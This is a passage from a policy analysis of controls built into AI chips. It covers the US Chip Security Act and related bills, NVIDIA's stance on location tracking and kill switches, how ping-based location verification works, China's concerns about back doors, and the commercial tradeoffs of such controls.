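| The chip is running approved firmware | Both | Measurements that match reference values | Yes, with the same weakness; the kernel driver is not covered |
| The chip cannot go back to older firmware | Regulator | A signed reading of the rollback counter | Not in NVIDIA's published results |
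| The firmware enforces the limit | Regulator | Independent review, tied to the reference values | No |
| Only authorised people can sign firmware and licences | Regulator | Audits of key storage; shared signing; a log of every signed file | No public evidence for firmware keys; licence keys do not exist yet |
| Nobody has physically altered the chips | Regulator | Unannounced inspections of a random sample; packaging that shows tampering | Mostly no; NVIDIA's site visits check location |
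| A withheld capability is off for good | Regulator | A fuse reading with a published meaning, and a review showing no way around it | No; NVIDIA's chips measure fuses, but its reference files do not name the records |

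## What lawmakers, chip makers and buyers say about controls built into AI chips

Chip makers would have to supply most of the evidence that a regulator lacks, and they are unlikely to produce it unless a law or a big customer requires it. In early December 2026, the US Congress was close to requiring checks on where exported AI chips are, but not locks on what they can do. The main bill on the subject does not go as far as requiring kill switches, and NVIDIA, whose chips are at the centre of the dispute, opposes them.

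Nearly everyone who speaks publicly about these controls has something to gain or lose. A lawmaker who says the technology exists is also arguing for a bill. A chip maker's statement is good evidence of what the company will accept at the time, but weak evidence of what its engineers could build.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 26 March 2026. The bill-tracking page *Chip Security Act* on wtfvote.us records the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote. Either way, the bill seems to have met little resistance in committee. The week before the vote, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted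 for allegedly diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers. Committee chairman Brian Mast said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the aim was to keep exported chips away from the Chinese military.

Under the Chip Security Act, the Secretary of Commerce would require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's definition, which covers any "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". The mechanism could therefore be in firmware, but the bill does not require that. Rehman counts about four options, any one of which would be enough, and Commerce would choose among them. They include periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, which need no change to the chip, and ping-based checks, in which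 the chip answers a signal from a server at a known location.

Commerce would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement, so if the bill became law in December 2026, the deadline would be December 2027. The original version had shorter deadlines, and Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened them. Rehman has no legal training and worries that AI will advance faster than the deadlines allow. Still, Rehman is right to object that an audit that is only "periodic" may give an owner enough warning to move chips in or out beforehand.

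Commerce would have to ensure reliable detection of diverted chips only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques feasible on the day the bill became law. If the industry persuaded Commerce that chips could not report their location reliably, Commerce could legally accept inventories instead. Read literally, the clause would also exclude techniques that became feasible after that day.

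None of this restricts what a chip can do. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The quoted words don't ban such mechanisms, although CAIS Action Fund describes the clause as a ban. A manufacturer could still add a kill switch, and the clause does not obviously prevent the government from asking for one under another law.

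### Three bills headed for the defence bill

On 5 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was not yet law. Its supporters planned to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding three chip bills to the defence bill. Scott had not signalled support for them before, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, wrote that nobody else needed to approve attaching the bills. Faisal also cited Bloomberg as reporting that Congress might release the whole package within days.

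| Bill | What it would do | Would it limit what an exported chip can do? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and their equals to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; let Congress block licences for other advanced chips within 30 days; restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad | No; it limits who can buy or use them |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad | No |
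| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of the equipment that makes advanced chips | No; it concerns factories |

The final wording could still differ from what the committee approved in March, and the president would have to sign the package or Congress would have to override a veto. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that the president may have little choice but to bargain. Some conservatives wanted the chip measures left out. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argued for a defence bill that would protect American technology without harming the country's AI chip industry.

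Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, wants each exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". This is modest compared with the licensing designs.

### "Potentially infeasible" in public, "of course" in private

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group whose members include NVIDIA and AMD, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up in private, the reaction of NVIDIA's own people was "yeah, of course we can do this". The magazine published his account on 12 November, and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises it.

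Foster wants the bill to pass, and he acknowledges that NVIDIA never put the statement in writing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026), NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Even if Foster is right, the association was not necessarily dishonest. It speaks for many companies, whose chips may be harder to adapt than NVIDIA's, and a mandate can be difficult to carry out across thousands of customers even when the chip can answer a ping.

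NVIDIA's later actions make Foster's account more believable. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that NVIDIA says its graphics processors can already gather the timing data needed for a location check. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence and confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in. NVIDIA would not say whether this could prevent smuggling. Less than a year later, it was promoting the same software as a tool against smuggling and diversion, and requiring neoclouds abroad to use it.

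The politics of chip controls changed much more than the chips themselves. NVIDIA made its announcement on 30 November, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress over reports that its most advanced chips had reached China. Bloomberg described the new programme as a shift from NVIDIA's past opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Jim Banks accused NVIDIA of spending $5 million lobbying against an earlier chip bill of his and now claiming to support it. A chip maker's willingness to cooperate can evidently change within months, so a policy that depends on it could fail just as quickly once the political pressure eases.

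NVIDIA gave no start date for the new requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Customers with nothing to hide are the most likely to run the software.

NVIDIA has shown no comparable shift on kill switches. In August 2025 it argued that they would give hackers a way into its chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor," the company wrote. The objection is serious because anyone who stole the key to a shutdown command could use it against every customer at once. But it is strongest against a secret function. Designers of a licensing scheme could publish everything except the signing keys, as designers of ordinary encryption do, although the keys would still be worth stealing. NVIDIA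 also has a commercial reason to object, since a customer who fears a shutdown may buy from someone else.

Foster's story provides very little evidence about gated capabilities. The safeguards NVIDIA reportedly called feasible were those in a bill about chip location, and a company could agree to report where its chips are but refuse to build anything that turns them off.

### How well a location check would work

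In a ping-based check, a server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, and the chip signs a reply that proves its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because signals can't travel faster than light. That rules out any data centre in mainland China. The chip is probably much closer, since signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light and network equipment adds delays.

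An owner can delay a chip's reply to make the chip seem farther from the server, but can't make it seem closer. This helps regulators because smugglers want a chip in China to appear to be still in Malaysia. To fake that, they would have to extract the chip's signing key and use it to reply from another device near the server. The key's security therefore matters as much here as it does for attestation.

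A slow reply is much harder to interpret, because it might mean that the chip has moved or only that the network is congested. A missing reply could mean that someone has smuggled the chip, unplugged it for repairs or put it in storage.

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, judged location methods by whether someone can verify the results, how accurate and secure the methods are, and how easily they can be repeated. It found ping-based checks and physical inspections the most feasible. CSET considers pings more robust than inventory tools or inspections by video or mail. Pings also cost less than site visits in the long run as the number of chips grows. CSET recommends using pings widely and sending inspectors to investigate suspicious results.

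CSET concluded that location checks would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". They would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but CSET also found significant shortcomings that it thinks the debate has neglected. One is their limited accuracy, which CSET puts at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, which would satisfy Warren, but not to distinguish between data centres in the same city.

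*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), was much more optimistic about cost. It estimated that a software-only scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The two judgements may not conflict, because the software is only part of what CSET recommends. Inspectors, servers in many places and someone to run them would all add to the cost. The IAPS figure is best read as the cost of getting chips to respond to location checks, excluding the cost of acting on the results.

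CSET would let companies try several methods before the government mandated any, and the Chip Security Act would likewise allow a choice of mechanisms. But the act would also accept inventories, which CSET considers weaker than pings. If Commerce left the choice to companies and never narrowed it, many would presumably pick the cheapest mechanism.

CSET also recommends that a government-certified third party operate the location servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Fleet Intelligence is open to such a conflict because NVIDIA makes the software and also sells the chips, so it could lose a customer by reporting one. CSET would also keep a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after the chip changes hands. Otherwise the records could end at the first resale.

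Critics of the whole idea argue that a chip's location may reveal little about who benefits from it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that could be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The example is sound, and the AI Overwatch Act's limits on remote use are meant to address the problem. The article also calls real-time tracking infeasible at scale. That objection is less convincing, because catching a diverted chip does not require it, and a weekly or monthly check might be enough.

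The amount of smuggling suggests that even an imperfect check could find some smuggled chips. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is over four times the number of chips Fleet Intelligence covered in November 2026. Huang acknowledged to the Senate that computers containing NVIDIA chips are being smuggled into China.

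Location checks and capability locks would share much of their infrastructure, such as the secret key in each chip and the register of chips. They differ mainly in what happens after a failed check. Under the Chip Security Act, a chip that failed a location check would keep working while officials investigated. The bill does not require a kill switch, but a manufacturer could later add an automatic shutdown through a firmware update, and a suspicious buyer might object to location checks for that reason.

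### China's suspicion of back doors

China's government had already raised that objection. At the end of July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors in the H20, an AI chip with reduced performance made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features on exported chips, but published no evidence that the H20 contained a back door. NVIDIA published its statement against kill switches about a week later, so the company was trying to reassure Chinese customers as well as influence American lawmakers.

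Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the H20. It is hard to judge how much the alleged back doors influenced this, because Beijing also wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that Beijing can approve imports selectively, or allow them only if the buyer also purchases domestic alternatives. A security scare gives Beijing a convenient reason to do either, but the concern may also be sincere, since American officials would object to Chinese processors that Beijing could switch off.

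The same pattern appeared with the H200, a more powerful chip that Washington allows into China case by case. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of them were in Hong Kong in November 2026, waiting to go to the mainland. Beijing had let some through but had not approved large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had each obtained roughly 10,000. The Chip Security Act was not in force, so its mechanisms cannot have caused the delay, although the prospect of them might have contributed.

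When American lawmakers moved to add the three chip bills to the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing objected on broader grounds, denouncing the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Removing the location checks would therefore not have satisfied Beijing, because the other two bills would still have cut China off from advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

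### Lost sales and new markets

Opponents of controls argue that foreign customers will buy from other suppliers rather than accept a chip that someone in the United States can track or turn off. They say American companies would lose sales and Washington would lose influence over the chips those customers use. Supporters reply that chips with controls could go to customers who cannot get chips without them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Huizenga introduced it, makes this case in its findings, which suggest that better detection of smuggling might allow more flexible export rules and larger, faster shipments to partner countries.

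Three companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, said much the same in a June 2026 letter to congressional leaders. They predicted higher sales, quicker export approvals and access to new markets, according to an NBC News report relayed by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. The companies acknowledged that they develop location technology and would benefit from the bill. Their forecast deserves about as much trust as the chip industry's warning about lost exports, since both come from companies with money at stake.

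Controls pay for themselves for a chip maker only if the new sales they make possible exceed the existing foreign sales they drive away, plus the cost of the controls. If a chip maker has $100 billion in foreign sales and loses 3% of them, new customers would have to replace $3 billion in sales before covering the cost of the controls. The public debate has mostly gone on without estimates of either lost or new sales, and both probably differ a great deal between markets.

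Customers in countries that can already buy freely gain nothing from a control. Most would probably tolerate a location check, which means some paperwork and some loss of privacy. It would be much harder to persuade them to accept a lock, because their data centres would depend on licences from abroad. American chip policy also changes quickly. The rule that allowed the A800 lasted about a year, and the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block some licences that officials had been ready to grant. Buyers of a chip whose licence must be renewed would face that political risk for as long as they used the chip.

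The supporters' reply is strongest in places where approval is possible but uncertain. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) names Malaysia and Singapore as countries affected by new American rules on remote access to AI chips. A cloud company there might well accept a location check if it could get its chips sooner by doing so. NVIDIA appears to be offering this kind of bargain already. According to a report described in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

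For the bargain to work in China, Washington would have to allow a locked chip that it would otherwise forbid, and Beijing would have to let its companies depend on a chip that Americans could disable. As Faisal describes it, the AI Overwatch Act would bar Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months, with no exception for locked chips. Beijing's treatment of the H20 and the H200 suggests that it would be even less willing to accept a chip that really could be controlled remotely. NVIDIA also has less to lose in China than it once did. It made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in its latest quarter, but has told investors to expect no revenue from the country.

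The demand for smuggled chips shows that many Chinese buyers still prefer American hardware when they can get it. But smuggled chips work without a lock, so this demand is not evidence that buyers would accept one. A Commerce rule would apply to NVIDIA's American competitors too, so a buyer who switched suppliers to avoid it would need a foreign chip that was good enough and available in quantity. The MATCH Act is meant to make such chips harder for China to produce. If it succeeds, fewer customers will be able to switch, but Beijing will have even more reason to develop suppliers outside US control.

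How cloud companies respond to Fleet Intelligence should be better evidence than any of these predictions. If most of them install it and keep buying chips, the fear that location checks will drive customers away will look exaggerated. That would not show how they would react to a chip that stopped working when its licence expired.
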